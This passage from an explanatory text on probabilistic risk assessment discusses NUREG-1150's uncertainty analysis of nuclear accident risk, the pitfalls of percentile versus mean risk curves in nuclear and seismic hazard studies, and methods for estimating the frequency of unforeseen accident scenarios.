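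| Pₙ(i→j) | Fraction of those melts that take course j through the containment | Meant to be the same, but harder to classify |
| Pₙ(j→k) | 1 if course j leads to release group k in this sample, otherwise 0 | Epistemic |
| Pₖ(X) | Probability that the weather turns release k into more than X deaths | Aleatory, and identical in every sample |

The containment stage is harder to classify because some of its probabilities could belong to either layer. For example, the analysts put the chance that water could cool the melted fuel outside the reactor vessel at between 20% and 90%, depending on the conditions. If the outcome varies from accident to accident, that figure is a frequency and belongs in every sample. If the outcome would always be the same, as with the possible flaw in the concrete, some samples should use 0 and the others 1. Otherwise, the family of curves will be too narrow.

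The last term, Pₖ(X), has no n because the analysts ran out of time to include uncertainty about consequences. All 200 curves therefore use the same 52 estimates of harm. The Lewis committee had objected to a similar omission in the 1975 study, but NUREG-1150 still used a single value, 400 rems to the bone marrow, for the dose that would kill half the people exposed.

The analysts also used a fixed value for the share of nearby residents who would ignore an order to evacuate. This was 5% in a 1987 draft and 0.5% in the final version, changed after they looked at how people had responded when a nuclear emergency plan was used for a chemical accident. A tenfold change in this value can move the curves for early deaths, but the spread of the 200 samples doesn't include that uncertainty.

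### The four plotted curves

To draw the summary curves, the analysts took one number of deaths at a time. At 100 cancer deaths, for example, each of the 200 curves gives a frequency. The analysts sorted these frequencies and used the tenth lowest as the 5th percentile. They found the median and the 95th percentile from the same list, and averaged the frequencies to get the mean. They repeated this at 105 deaths, and so on along the axis.

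The NRC warned that the resulting curves "do not represent specific observations". The sample that is tenth lowest at 100 deaths may rank differently at 1,000, so a percentile curve computed point by point can follow different samples at different death counts.

For cancer deaths at Surry, the median curve reads as follows:

| Cancer deaths exceeded | Median frequency per year | Equivalent to once in about |
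|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 250,000 to 330,000 years |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 years |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 million years |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 200 million years |

At 1,000 deaths, 95% of the sampled frequencies are below 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or once in 250,000 years. That figure covers only accidents that start inside the plant and does not account for uncertainty in the consequence estimates.

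### Where the mean leaves the band

On the chart for early deaths, the mean curve is above the 95th percentile curve beyond about 150 deaths. This happens because a few very high samples raise the mean without changing the 95th percentile. Suppose 195 of 200 samples give a frequency of 10⁻¹⁰ a year for some accident and the other five give 10⁻⁸. The 95th percentile is 10⁻¹⁰, but the mean is 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and 72% of it comes from the five high samples.

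When the mean is above the 95th percentile, at least 190 of the 200 samples are below the mean. The NRC concluded that fewer than 10 samples determined the mean in this part of the Surry chart. The mean for early deaths is especially likely to depend on a few samples because radiation kills quickly only above a threshold dose, which the model set at 150 rems for bone marrow. A sample therefore adds to the far end of the curve only if it gives an appreciable frequency to a very large release. The model has no threshold for cancer, so even small releases contribute to cancer deaths.

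The cancer results are skewed too, though less severely. Sample 4 gives an average of 5.0 × 10⁻³ cancer deaths a year, which is close to both the mean of all the samples and their 75th percentile. The lowest sample gives 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ and the highest 7.5 × 10⁻², nearly a thousand times as much. The highest sample alone contributes about 7% of the mean.

A mean that depends on so few samples varies with the random draw. In the third volume of *Severe Accident Risks* (1991), which answers comments on the drafts, the NRC staff said that a different set of draws could change the estimated means by up to a factor of two.

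The skew also makes it harder to say which accidents matter most. Suppose there are four samples. In three, the total risk is 1 unit, and steam explosions cause 10% of it. In the fourth, the total is 100 units, and steam explosions cause 90%. The average of the four percentages is 30%, but steam explosions account for 88% of the mean risk. The NRC described both calculations and said there was no consensus on which was better. An engineer who wants to lower the mean should use the second, though it mostly reflects the fourth sample.

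### The expert panels

Experts supplied the distributions for the inputs that seemed most uncertain and most important to the risk and that lacked widely accepted data. The NRC assembled seven panels of three to ten people from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors. One panel dealt only with the pump seals whose failure the Zion study had missed. Another estimated how much the pressure in the containment would rise when melted fuel broke through the reactor vessel.

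Specialists in decision analysis first trained the experts to express their judgements as probabilities. The training covered the common tendency to be overconfident and included practice questions with known answers. The experts then had one to four months to study the issues, run calculations and look for more data. At a final meeting they explained their methods to each other but did not discuss their estimates, because people in groups tend to conform. They then gave their estimates in separate private interviews.

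The analysts averaged the experts' distributions within each panel, weighting them equally, because many studies had found that this simple method performed best. Averaging turns disagreement between experts into epistemic uncertainty. If one of two experts is certain that a containment would fail at a given pressure and the other is certain that it would hold, the containment fails in about half the samples.

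The expert panels shared their evidence but then gave opinions, which Kaplan advised analysts not to ask for. Different experts with the same evidence might have given different opinions. The NRC acknowledged this, calling the result a distribution "of belief rather than of knowledge" and cautioning that the true value could fall outside the experts' combined range.

### Criticism of the drafts

The NRC had adopted this careful procedure because critics attacked the first draft, published in February 1987. The draft drew 55 letters, totalling about 800 pages, and three committees reviewed it. Farmer and Rasmussen sat on one committee and Apostolakis on another. The committees praised the attempt to quantify uncertainty in the models as well as in the data, but they and the letter writers objected to how the staff had obtained expert judgements, and many found the calculations impossible to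 follow.

Some critics wanted the staff to leave a quantity out of the uncertainty analysis if there was too little data to support a judgement. The NRC refused, because a lack of data often makes a quantity an important source of uncertainty. The NRC was right, since leaving a quantity out means giving it a single value, as if it were known. But judgements made with little data can be unreliable, as the staff's own example shows. In 1987, engineers at Sandia slowly raised the pressure inside a scale model of a concrete containment until it failed. Organizations in the United States and abroad had tried to predict where it would fail and at what pressure, and only one prediction was close.

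Others suggested using optimistic, central and pessimistic cases instead of random sampling. The staff replied that this would combine many pessimistic assumptions without showing how likely they were to be true together. The first draft had used a few discrete values for each uncertain input, often with heavy weights on the extremes, and the staff replaced these with continuous distributions.

The first draft had also displayed ranges without a mean or any other central estimate. Critics said this drew attention to the extremes and hid the progress made since 1975. In response, the staff adopted histograms marked with the mean, median, and 5th and 95th percentiles, along with the risk curves. Critics also asked for consistent use of "frequency" and "probability", which Kaplan and Garrick had distinguished six years earlier. The staff said it had improved its usage.

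Some found it hard to believe that a dozen years of research had increased the uncertainty. The staff replied that the 1975 study had rigorously calculated only the uncertainty in component failure rates and had relied on coarse judgement for the rest. The Lewis committee's findings support this reply. A band can widen because analysts have learned about effects they previously ignored.

The NRC published a second draft in June 1989, and reviewers thought it much better. Herbert Kouts, who had led one of the earlier committees, chaired a new one that endorsed the charts. The new committee said the preference for quoting the mean or the median "depends on the precise question being asked".

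Kouts's committee still thought the panels had too many analysts and too few people with practical engineering experience. It singled out a judgement that equipment would fail 70–80% of the time if temperatures exceeded its qualification limits, because nobody had calculated how hot the equipment itself would become. The staff answered that the experts had received information on equipment tolerances and on the temperatures at which lubricants break down, but this information did not include the calculation the committee wanted.

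The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was more sceptical about the later stages of an accident, where knowledge of the physics was sparse. It wrote that "with insufficient information there can be no experts". It also suspected a bias toward people whose organizations depended on NRC funding. The staff replied that the study itself had supported about 30% of the experts, other NRC projects 45%, and the nuclear industry 25%. Those figures put the NRC's share at about three-quarters, which does little to remove the suspicion. The staff agreed with reviewers that the procedure was too slow and expensive for most future studies.

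### Comparison with the safety goals

The NRC had set health goals in its 1986 policy statement on safety goals. To compare the plants with these goals, the analysts calculated the average person's risk of early death for those living within 1 mile of each plant and of fatal cancer for those within 10 miles. The comparison at Indian Point had used 50 miles for cancer. Each sample gave one number for each measure, averaged over all releases and all weather. The comparison with the goals therefore used a distribution of individual risks rather than the risk curves, which show how many people might die in a single accident.

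All five plants were below both goals. One objection to the first draft was that such a finding would discourage further improvements. The staff disagreed and pointed out that the plants had made many improvements since 1987, some of them because of the study.

The comparison did not include deaths caused by radiation after an earthquake. The analysts had calculated these for Surry and Peach Bottom, but the NRC left them out of the report because of unresolved questions about how to treat the other harm from a large earthquake. The omission could matter, as the earthquake figures for Zion had shown. The missing uncertainty about consequences also directly affects the comparison with both health goals. Kouts's committee advised caution in comparing the results with the goals because of such gaps and the uncertainty in the methods and data. It also advised caution about any estimated core damage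 frequency much below 10⁻⁵ a year, because human errors and external events that the analysts had not modelled could easily add more than that.

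## What percentile curves do and do not show

A percentile curve need not be a member of the family, though it is easy to mistake for one. It passes through the same percentile at each size of harm, so if every curve in the family falls or stays level from left to right, the percentile curve does too. But it can switch from one curve to another along the way, as it did at Surry. A family of three curves is enough to show the problem this causes.

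### Three crossing curves

Suppose an analyst has three theories about a plant and thinks them equally probable. The theories give three complete risk curves, A, B and C (in earlier examples, these letters stood for single scenarios). To keep the arithmetic short, every accident kills either 10 people or 1,000.

| Curve | Frequency per year of 10 deaths or more | Frequency per year of 1,000 deaths or more | Expected deaths per year |
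|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.110 |
| B | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.011 |
| C | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.100 |
| Pointwise median | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.020 |
| Mean | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.074 |
| Highest value at each size | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 0.199 |
| Lowest value at each size | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.002 |

Under A and B, one accident in 1,000 is a large one, but B has a tenth as many accidents of each kind. Under C, accidents are rarer still, but each one kills 1,000 people. An analyst might hold theory C if only accidents that broke open the containment could hurt anyone.

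Theory B gives the middle frequency at 10 deaths, and theory A gives it at 1,000. The median curve therefore runs from B to A, and none of the three theories predicts it. The upper edge runs from A to C, so a plant that matched it would have both A's frequent small accidents and C's large ones. It would kill almost twice as many people a year as the worst of the three theories predicts. No theory predicts the lower edge either, which implies less than a fifth of the deaths that B predicts.

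The median curve also understates the median number of deaths predicted per year. The three theories predict 0.110, 0.011 and 0.100 deaths a year, so the median is 0.100, but calculating deaths from the median curve gives 0.020, a fifth of that. The mean curve does give the mean of the three predictions, 0.074.

### Why averages survive addition

Every accident in the example kills at least 10 people, and the large ones kill a further 990. If F(10) and F(1,000) are the two frequencies on a curve, the expected number of deaths per year is:

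10 × F(10) + 990 × F(1,000)

An analyst can compute this sum for each curve and average the three results, or average the frequencies first and compute the sum once. Both methods give the same answer because the order of addition makes no difference.

A percentile depends on how the curves rank, and the ranking here changes between the two terms. The first term is 0.1 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.001 for C, so the middle value is 0.01. The second is 0.0099 for A, 0.00099 for B and 0.099 for C, so the middle value is 0.0099. These middle values add up to the median curve's 0.020, but the first comes from theory B and the second from theory A. C has the smallest first term and by far the largest second term, so its total is close to A's.

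The problem disappears if the curves never cross. In the earlier family of two curves, a single doubtful estimate raised all the frequencies tenfold, so one curve lay above the other at every size of harm. Percentile curves summarize such a family reliably. Curves cross when the analyst is unsure of both the severity and the frequency of accidents, or when large and small accidents have different causes.

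Multiplying percentiles causes similar trouble. The review *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity* explains that engineers can find the mean earthquake risk to a nuclear plant by combining the mean curve for ground shaking with the mean curve for the plant's fragility, which is its chance of failing at each level of shaking. This works as long as the uncertainties in the two curves are independent. Percentiles do not combine this way even then. If two independent factors have log-normal distributions of equal width, multiplying their 95th percentiles gives the 99th percentile of the product. An analyst who uses the 95th percentile at every stage to be cautious therefore does not get the 95th percentile of the overall risk.

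### What a 90% band covers

The 90% confidence in a band between the 5th and 95th percentile curves applies to one size of harm at a time. An appendix to the National Research Council's *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996), about an underground repository for radioactive waste in New Mexico, applies the 0.9 degree of belief to "a particular consequence value", in this case an amount of radioactive material released.

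The band has a 90% probability of containing the true curve at any one size of harm. Readers often assume the same probability applies to the whole curve, but it can be lower. Suppose a family has 20 equally probable curves, and the band leaves out the highest and the lowest at each size. If the same two curves are outside everywhere, the other 18 are wholly inside, and the probability for the whole curve is also 90%. But if two curves are outside at 10 deaths and two others at 1,000, only 16 are inside at both. If a new pair is outside at each of five sizes, half the curves leave the band somewhere, and with ten sizes all of them do.

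Real families of curves fall between these extremes, because a curve that is high at 100 deaths is usually high at 105 too. The loss of confidence can still be large. In the three-curve example, two of the three theories are at or below the median curve at 10 deaths, and two are at or below it at 1,000 deaths, but only B is at or below it at both. The analyst is therefore 67% confident at each size but only 33% confident about the whole curve. A regulator compares the whole curve with an acceptance line.

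Specialists can also mistake a pair of percentile curves for bounds on the whole curve. In *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva plot the 10th and 90th percentile curves for earthquake shaking in two Italian cities, Cosenza and Bologna. They state that the true curve should lie between these curves with 80% probability. But they fitted a separate distribution at each level of shaking, so the 80% applies to one level at a time. It would apply to the whole curve only if the same models were extreme at every level.

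The National Research Council's appendix compares percentile curves from two independent random samples, which should differ little if the sampling is sound. This is a useful check on whether the analyst has calculated each percentile curve accurately. It does not show whether individual risk curves stay within the band, because two samples can produce nearly the same band even when many of the curves in both go outside it.

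The band covers only the epistemic uncertainty about the long-run frequency of accidents, so it is not a forecast that 90% of years will have a death toll inside it. Under the three theories, that frequency is between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² a year. Even if A, the theory with the highest frequency, is right, 99 years in 100 pass without a death, so a 90% range for next year's death toll contains only zero.

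### The dispute over earthquake hazard

The mean curve passes the arithmetic tests that the median curve fails, yet many engineers use percentiles. Earthquake specialists debated which to use in *Earthquake Spectra* in 2005. Their hazard curves give the yearly frequency of ground shaking at or above each level, so they are risk curves with shaking in place of harm. Specialists usually produce a family of these curves from a logic tree, which branches wherever they disagree, for example about how quickly shaking weakens with distance. Each branch has a weight, and each path through the tree produces a curve whose weight is the product of the weights along the path. Four disagreements with two options each would give 16 curves.

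In *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (2005), McGuire, Cornell and Toro argued that anyone who needs a single curve for a decision should always use the mean. They thought this fitted modern interpretations of probability, existing safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. The last point is strong, because a cost-benefit analysis adds up losses.

Musson (2005) took the same side in *Against fractiles* ("fractile" is another word for percentile). Marzocchi and colleagues summarize this view as holding that the mean hazard is the hazard, and that using percentiles abandons the probabilistic reasoning. They place Abrahamson and Bommer, who also wrote in the journal that year, among those who describe the hazard by its percentiles.

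Marzocchi and colleagues favour showing the whole distribution, and explain why with coins. Tim has two biased coins, which land heads 40% and 30% of the time. Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. Someone picks Tim or Tom at random, and that boy picks one of his coins at random and tosses it. The probability of heads is 54%. If the whole procedure is repeated for every toss, the long-run frequency of heads will also be 54%. But if the same unknown coin is used every time, the long-run frequency will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%. They think earthquake hazard resembles the second case, because a site has one true hazard curve and the specialists don't know which it is.

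They are right that the mean does not estimate what a long record would show, and this matters when testing a model. Suppose the chosen coin lands heads 72 times in 100 tosses. A scientist who kept only the mean would reject the model, because a coin with a 0.54 chance of heads would land heads at least 72 times in fewer than one in 1,000 such sets of tosses. A scientist who kept the full list would conclude that the coin is probably one of Tom's. Marzocchi and colleagues warn that testing real hazard models against the mean alone can likewise lead to rejecting reliable models.

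They go too far, though, in claiming that the mean represents the distribution no better than the median or the mode. By Howard's rule, the probability of a single event is the mean, so the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.54 in both versions of the story. The median has no single value here, because half the probability is on coins at 0.4 or below and the other half on coins at 0.7 or above. We need the mean to make decisions that depend on expected losses, although testing against a long record requires the distribution.

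### Weights, models and the choice of percentile

Both camps rely on the weights in the logic tree. To treat these as probabilities, an analyst has to assume that exactly one branch at each fork is correct. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubted that real trees meet this requirement. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replied that such objections are an obstacle only to someone who believes that a branch represents a "true" model. Others had suggested that a weight is the probability that a model is the one that should be used. This definition avoids the word "true" but leaves open how to check whether a weight is good.

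Marzocchi and colleagues prefer to treat the models as a sample from a wider range of opinion. Their Italian example has 15 models, each combining one of five models of how often earthquakes happen with one of three models of how the ground shakes. They calculate about a 13% chance that the true value lies outside the range of the 15 results, so the top curve on such a chart is not a worst case. Marzocchi and Jordan (2017), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Seismic Hazard Analysis*, base this approach on exchangeability, defining the unknown frequency by an exchangeable series of observations.

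Percentile curves also depend on which uncertainties the analyst classes as epistemic, a weakness that a review panel described in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*. Suppose a site lies in a region with ten districts. One specialist assumes that earthquakes strike the region at random, so the site suffers strong shaking once in 1,000 years. Another thinks there is a single active fault, equally likely to be under any of the districts, which shakes the district above it once in 100 years and does no harm to the rest.

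| Measure for this site | Random earthquakes | One fault in an unknown place |
|---|---|---|
| Mean frequency per year | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Median | 10⁻³ | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |

The two specialists know equally little about where the next earthquake will strike, and their means agree. Their percentiles are completely different because the second specialist, by modelling the fault, has reclassified chance as ignorance. The panel concluded that a decision based on percentiles depends on an "essentially arbitrary" choice of model. That criticism holds for a decision covering a single year, but it seems too harsh for one covering a long period, because the two models give different predictions about repeated shaking, as the two descriptions of the flawed concrete did about repeated melts.

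The mean also has a weakness, already seen at Zion, because it rises with the uncertainty the analysts admit to. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) describes two large studies of nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States from the late 1980s and early 1990s, one by the Electric Power Research Institute and the other by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. For a given site, the median curves were broadly similar, but the Livermore curves were much more spread out, so their mean was significantly higher.

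Engineers sometimes prefer the median because it is more stable. In this case that stability was a poor guide, because comparing medians would have missed the two teams' disagreement about how much anyone knew. In 1992 Cornell proposed correcting studies with badly constrained uncertainty by multiplying their median by the ratio of mean to median in a better study. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas examined 30 assessments, nearly all for nuclear sites, and found that this ratio was only moderately related to the overall spread of the results. They think the ratio may be a poor measure of uncertainty.

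The mean curve is the most common choice in practice, according to *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity*, but Britain's nuclear regulator expects designers to use the level of shaking whose 84th percentile frequency is once in 10,000 years. The choice of percentile can greatly affect the design. The spread that Aldama-Bustos and Douglas report for the two most elaborate studies of the Beznau nuclear plant in Switzerland implies that the 84th percentile of shaking is roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times the median.

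Using the 84th percentile is usually more cautious than using the mean. But if the possible frequencies have a log-normal distribution, the mean exceeds the 84th percentile when that percentile is more than about seven times the median. Using the percentile is then less cautious, and this happens when the frequencies are most uncertain. In an extreme case, Surry's mean curve for early deaths rose above even the 95th percentile curve.

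Percentile curves have one advantage over mean curves: they come out the same whether they are taken vertically, across frequencies, or horizontally, across levels of shaking. This is because a curve that passes below a point on the chart also passes to the left of it. Mean curves depend on the direction. Designers often start with a frequency, such as once in 10,000 years, and read off the shaking, so they could average the shaking levels at that frequency instead of averaging the frequencies, as the usual mean curve does. Suppose two equally credible curves give 0.1 g and 0.4 g at that frequency (g is the acceleration due to gravity), and on both of them twice the shaking is eight times rarer. Averaging the shaking levels gives 0.25 g, while the usual mean curve gives 0.32 g.

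The National Academies panel said that a decision should depend on the mean estimate alone if that estimate is unlikely to change during a project's life. If it could change, the owner also has to consider how far, because strengthening a finished building after the estimate rises above a legal limit costs much more than the owner would gain from an equal fall. Neither case requires the usual percentile curves. The panel suggested showing each participating expert's mean curve instead, as a rough guide to where the group's mean might move. It admitted that this was only a substitute, since new evidence may not prove any of the present experts right.

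### Other ways to draw the family

The simplest alternative is to plot the curves themselves. A reader can then see where they cross, and every line on the chart is a possible answer. The NRC and the National Research Council both considered such a plot too crowded, although neither cited a test with readers. For Surry, the NRC did draw one individual curve, for sample 4, as a dashed line next to the four summary curves.

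Plotting the individual curves can also reveal clusters. Marzocchi and colleagues looked at 7,200 estimates for each of two Californian sites, all from a single logic tree. The estimates for Los Angeles formed one hump, but those for Redding formed two, with a gap between them. A chart with only the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles would look much the same for either pattern, and its median could run through values that hardly any model supports. The plot does not show whether the gap is real, because the models might represent two rival theories, one of which is right, or two extremes with the truth somewhere in between.

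An analyst can reduce the clutter by plotting a random selection, say 20 curves out of 200, but this is likely to miss the rare high ones. In the invented example from the last section, five samples out of 200 supplied 72% of the mean. A random 20 would miss all five about 59% of the time. If the analyst also plots the mean curve, the reader can at least see that something important is missing.

If the aim is a band that contains whole curves, the analyst can calculate a simultaneous band. With 200 sampled curves, the procedure is to:

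1. draw a central curve and measure the spread of the family at each size of harm;
2. find the size at which each sampled curve is furthest from the centre, measured in units of the local spread, and record that distance;
3. sort the 200 distances and take the 180th smallest;
4. draw the edges of the band that many units above and below the centre.

By construction, 180 of the 200 curves are inside the band along their whole length, but this band is wider than the ordinary 90% band. If the logarithms of the frequencies were normally distributed and independent at ten sizes of harm, it would have to be about 56% wider on a logarithmic scale, so edges a factor of 10 from the centre would move out to a factor of about 36. The frequencies on real curves are not independent from one size to the next, so the band needs less widening. Its edges may still not be possible risk curves, and they are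 not a sound basis for calculating expected deaths.

Statisticians can also rank whole curves by depth, which is how centrally each curve lies in the family. One version finds, for every pair of curves, the fraction of sizes at which a third curve lies between them. Of the two sizes, 10 and 1,000 deaths, A lies between the other curves only at 1,000 and B only at 10, so each scores one half. C is lowest at 10 deaths and highest at 1,000, so it scores zero. A stricter version requires a curve to lie between the others at every size, and gives all three a score of zero. In a large family, the analyst would draw the deepest curve as the central line and shade the region that the deepest half of the curves occupy. Unlike the pointwise median, this central line is always a member of the family.

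By this measure C is the least typical of the three curves, yet its prediction of 0.100 deaths a year is the median. Depth describes the shapes of the curves and does not measure total harm. If the decision depends on expected deaths, the analyst can sort the curves by expected deaths and plot the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles in full. In the example, C would be the middle curve. A fire service that has to prepare for accidents of 10 deaths or more would sort the curves by the frequency of such accidents, and its middle curve would be B.

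## Completeness of the scenario list

A family of risk curves covers only the accidents on the scenario list. Kaplan and Garrick discussed this in 1981 by paraphrasing a critic of the *Reactor Safety Study*, who points out that the real list is infinite and any analysis is finite. This critic will never trust even a careful analysis, because it leaves out the scenarios nobody has thought of.

Kaplan and Garrick thought the critic was right about the method but wrong to conclude that nobody should build reactors, because whatever a country does instead also needs a risk analysis, which will be incomplete too. Their reply depends on all the analyses being about equally incomplete. An industry that has run for a century has had more chances to discover unforeseen accident scenarios than one with a few hundred plant-years of experience, so the critic could still reasonably prefer the older technology.

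### Putting a number on "other"

Kaplan and Garrick's remedy was to end the list with a row for "other" scenarios. The analyst can then ask what probability to give that row, which they thought a less emotional question than "What about the things that you have not thought of?" They noted that the analyst always has some evidence, because no scenario in the category has happened yet. Any that had would be on the list under its own name. The analyst can use Bayes' theorem to turn this evidence into a distribution for the category's frequency. Their paper gives no numbers, but the calculation is short.

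Suppose plants of some type have run for 1,000 plant-years without an unlisted accident. If such accidents have a constant frequency φ, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−1000φ). The analyst also needs a prior. A common choice, due to the British scientist Harold Jeffreys, is proportional to 1/√φ. Multiplying the two gives:

p(φ | no accidents) ∝ φ^(−1/2) e^(−1000φ)

The mean of this distribution is 0.5/1,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, as if half an accident had happened. Other priors give different answers from the same record:

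| Prior | Mean frequency per year | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| All frequencies equally likely | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Jeffreys | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻³ |
| All orders of magnitude from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² equally likely | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All orders of magnitude from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² equally likely | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The highest mean is eleven times the lowest. The last two rows differ only in the lowest frequency the analyst considered, and the record gives almost no basis for choosing that limit.

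These frequencies are high for a reactor. If the unlisted accidents were core melts, the Jeffreys mean would exceed the reviewers' total for all fourteen leading sequences at Zion. Reactors have several layers of protection, so most surprises may well do no harm, and an engineer could choose a prior that favours much lower frequencies. The result would then depend almost entirely on the prior, because a clean record of 1,000 plant-years barely helps to distinguish between low frequencies. Such a record is 99% likely if the true frequency is 10⁻⁵ and 99.99% likely if it is 10⁻⁷.

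The calculation also doesn't estimate how many people an unlisted accident would kill. An "other" row with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁴ could be added to the earlier list of scenarios A, B and C, which kill 10, 100 and 1,000 people. If every unlisted accident kills 10 people, the frequency of 10 deaths or more rises by about 5%, and expected deaths rise from 0.3 a year to 0.305. If every one kills 1,000, the frequency of 1,000 deaths becomes six times as high, and expected deaths rise to 0.8 a year.

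Unlisted accidents might be more severe on average than listed ones, because nobody has designed safeguards against them, or less severe, because analysts search hardest for the most severe accidents. An analyst who assumes that the two groups are equally severe on average could therefore be wrong in either direction.

### A count that is always zero

Kaplan and Garrick set the number of unlisted accidents at zero for every plant, because analysts would have listed any that had happened. But this makes the count zero no matter how the plants perform. If two unforeseen accidents happened during the 1,000 plant-years and analysts then added them to the list, the "other" category would again be empty, and the Jeffreys prior would still give a mean of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

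The surprises seen so far give a better estimate of the frequency of future surprises. If a scenario missing from the original list has frequency λ, the probability that it happens exactly once in T years is λT e^(−λT). The probability that it doesn't happen at all is e^(−λT), and in that case it adds λ to the frequency of future surprises. Its expected addition is therefore λ e^(−λT), which is the probability of exactly one occurrence divided by T. Summing over all missing scenarios shows that the expected total frequency of those yet to appear equals the expected number seen exactly once, divided by T.

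Two different surprises in 1,000 plant-years thus suggest a rate of 2 × 10⁻³ a year for the rest, four times the Jeffreys mean. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate and also use it for undiscovered species. It is rough with only two events, and it is too high if engineers investigating the surprises found and fixed similar problems.

An analyst can also fix the list on a certain date and count only later events. A clean record since that date is real evidence, but it usually covers fewer plant-years. If the plants have run for only 100 plant-years since then, the Jeffreys mean is 5 × 10⁻³ per plant-year.

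Even the 1,000 plant-years may come from plants that differ in the relevant way. If the concern is an unknown fault in one kind of cooling system, and only 200 of those years involved that system, the other 800 provide almost no evidence about the fault.

### Departures from the plan

Another response to the critic is to search for scenarios more systematically. In a 1996 lecture, published the following year, Kaplan called this search "part science and a large part art". He uses the name "theory of scenario structuring" for the part of risk assessment that deals with this search.

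Building the scenario list starts from the as-planned scenario, s₀. For example, a small hospital might have a water tank on its roof. A float switch starts a pump when the water falls to a low mark and stops it when the tank is full. If the pump does not start and the water keeps falling, an alarm should sound so that a technician can fill the tank by hand.

The tank system's state at any moment is the water level and whether the pump is running. Kaplan pictured s₀ as a path through a system's possible states. For the tank, the path is a loop in which the level falls with the pump off and rises with the pump on. Every other scenario must leave this path somewhere. The event that makes it leave is the initiating event, and the scenario continues until it reaches an end state.

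An analyst can therefore ask what could go wrong at each point along the path. At the low mark, the pump might stay off. An event tree starting from that failure branches on whether the alarm sounds and whether the technician arrives in time, and ends with either a full tank or dry taps.

A fault tree built backward from the dry taps includes both an empty tank and a full tank with a blocked outlet pipe as possible causes. The forward tree does not include the blockage because it starts from a different event. Kaplan also suggested starting from a state in the middle, such as a tank that is a quarter full with the pump off, and building trees in both directions.

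### Looking from several sides

Hierarchical holographic modelling, devised by the systems engineer Yacov Haimes, breaks a system down from several points of view at once. *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2001) treats the resulting diagram as a picture of s₀. Each box contains actions or results needed for success, so it also represents every scenario in which at least one of them does not happen.

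The hospital's diagram might have four boxes, for the city water supply, electricity, equipment and staff. The equipment box requires the float to move freely, and the staff box requires someone to service the pump. The main attraction of the method is that it prompts people to consider requirements they might otherwise miss, as someone who thinks only about machinery might miss the need for staff.

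The scenario categories overlap, however. If a pump seizes because nobody serviced it, that is both an equipment failure and a staff failure. Suppose equipment failures happen 0.02 times a year and staff failures 0.015 times a year, with 0.01 a year counted in both. Adding the two frequencies gives 0.035, but the correct total is 0.025 because the sum counts the shared failures twice. The analyst has to correct for this overlap before drawing a risk curve.

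When there are hundreds of scenarios, calculating every frequency takes too long. In *Risk Filtering, Ranking, and Management Framework Using Hierarchical Holographic Modeling*, Haimes, Kaplan and Lambert (2002) proposed an eight-phase procedure that begins with a hierarchical holographic modeling diagram, screens the scenarios by qualitative judgement and leaves calculation for later phases. Screening saves work, but the discarded scenarios still contribute to the risk. For example, 300 discarded scenarios, each with a frequency just under 10⁻⁶ a year, could together add nearly 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year to the total frequency.

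### Trying to cause the failure

Kaplan also recommended anticipatory failure determination, which comes from TRIZ, a Russian theory of inventive problem solving. The analyst asks, "If I wanted to make something go wrong, how could I do it?" instead of asking what can go wrong. According to The TRIZ Journal, the method grew out of earlier work called "subversion analysis". *Book Review* (Domb, 2000) describes two versions. One explains a past failure by finding a way to produce it every time, which the investigators then test by experiment. The other looks for failures that have not happened yet.

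Suppose the hospital's pump fails to start once in ten years, and the alarm fails on 1 occasion in 50. An analyst who multiplies these expects the tank to run low without warning once in 500 years. A saboteur would look for a way to stop both at once, and would notice that the pump and the alarm use the same float, so wedging it in the raised position disables both.

Limescale can also jam the float, without any sabotage. If a stuck float accounts for a fifth of the times the pump fails to start, the frequency of running low without warning is 0.1 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.0216 a year, or about once in 46 years.

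This is a common-cause failure, and a good fault tree analyst might have found it anyway. In her review of the book, which Kaplan co-wrote, Domb praised its clarity and its case studies, including one on manufacturing bicycle fenders. But she was a TRIZ consultant, and well-chosen case studies cannot show how many failures the method misses.

### The 2001 refinement

Different search methods produce different scenario lists. Kaplan and colleagues thought this did not matter in practice, but it was awkward for a definition of risk that includes the list. They therefore proposed that each problem has a "true" set of scenarios, independent of the search method, and that any list an analyst makes approximates this set.

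The revised definition changes the 1981 view that risk is relative to the observer. The man with a rattlesnake in his mailbox would not have listed the snake, so on the original definition it was not part of his risk. On the revised definition, being bitten belongs to the true set of scenarios whether or not he has thought of it. Only the likelihoods still depend on what each person knows. The revision is an improvement because it lets us say that a list is incomplete. However, nobody can compare a list with the true set to check how closely they match.

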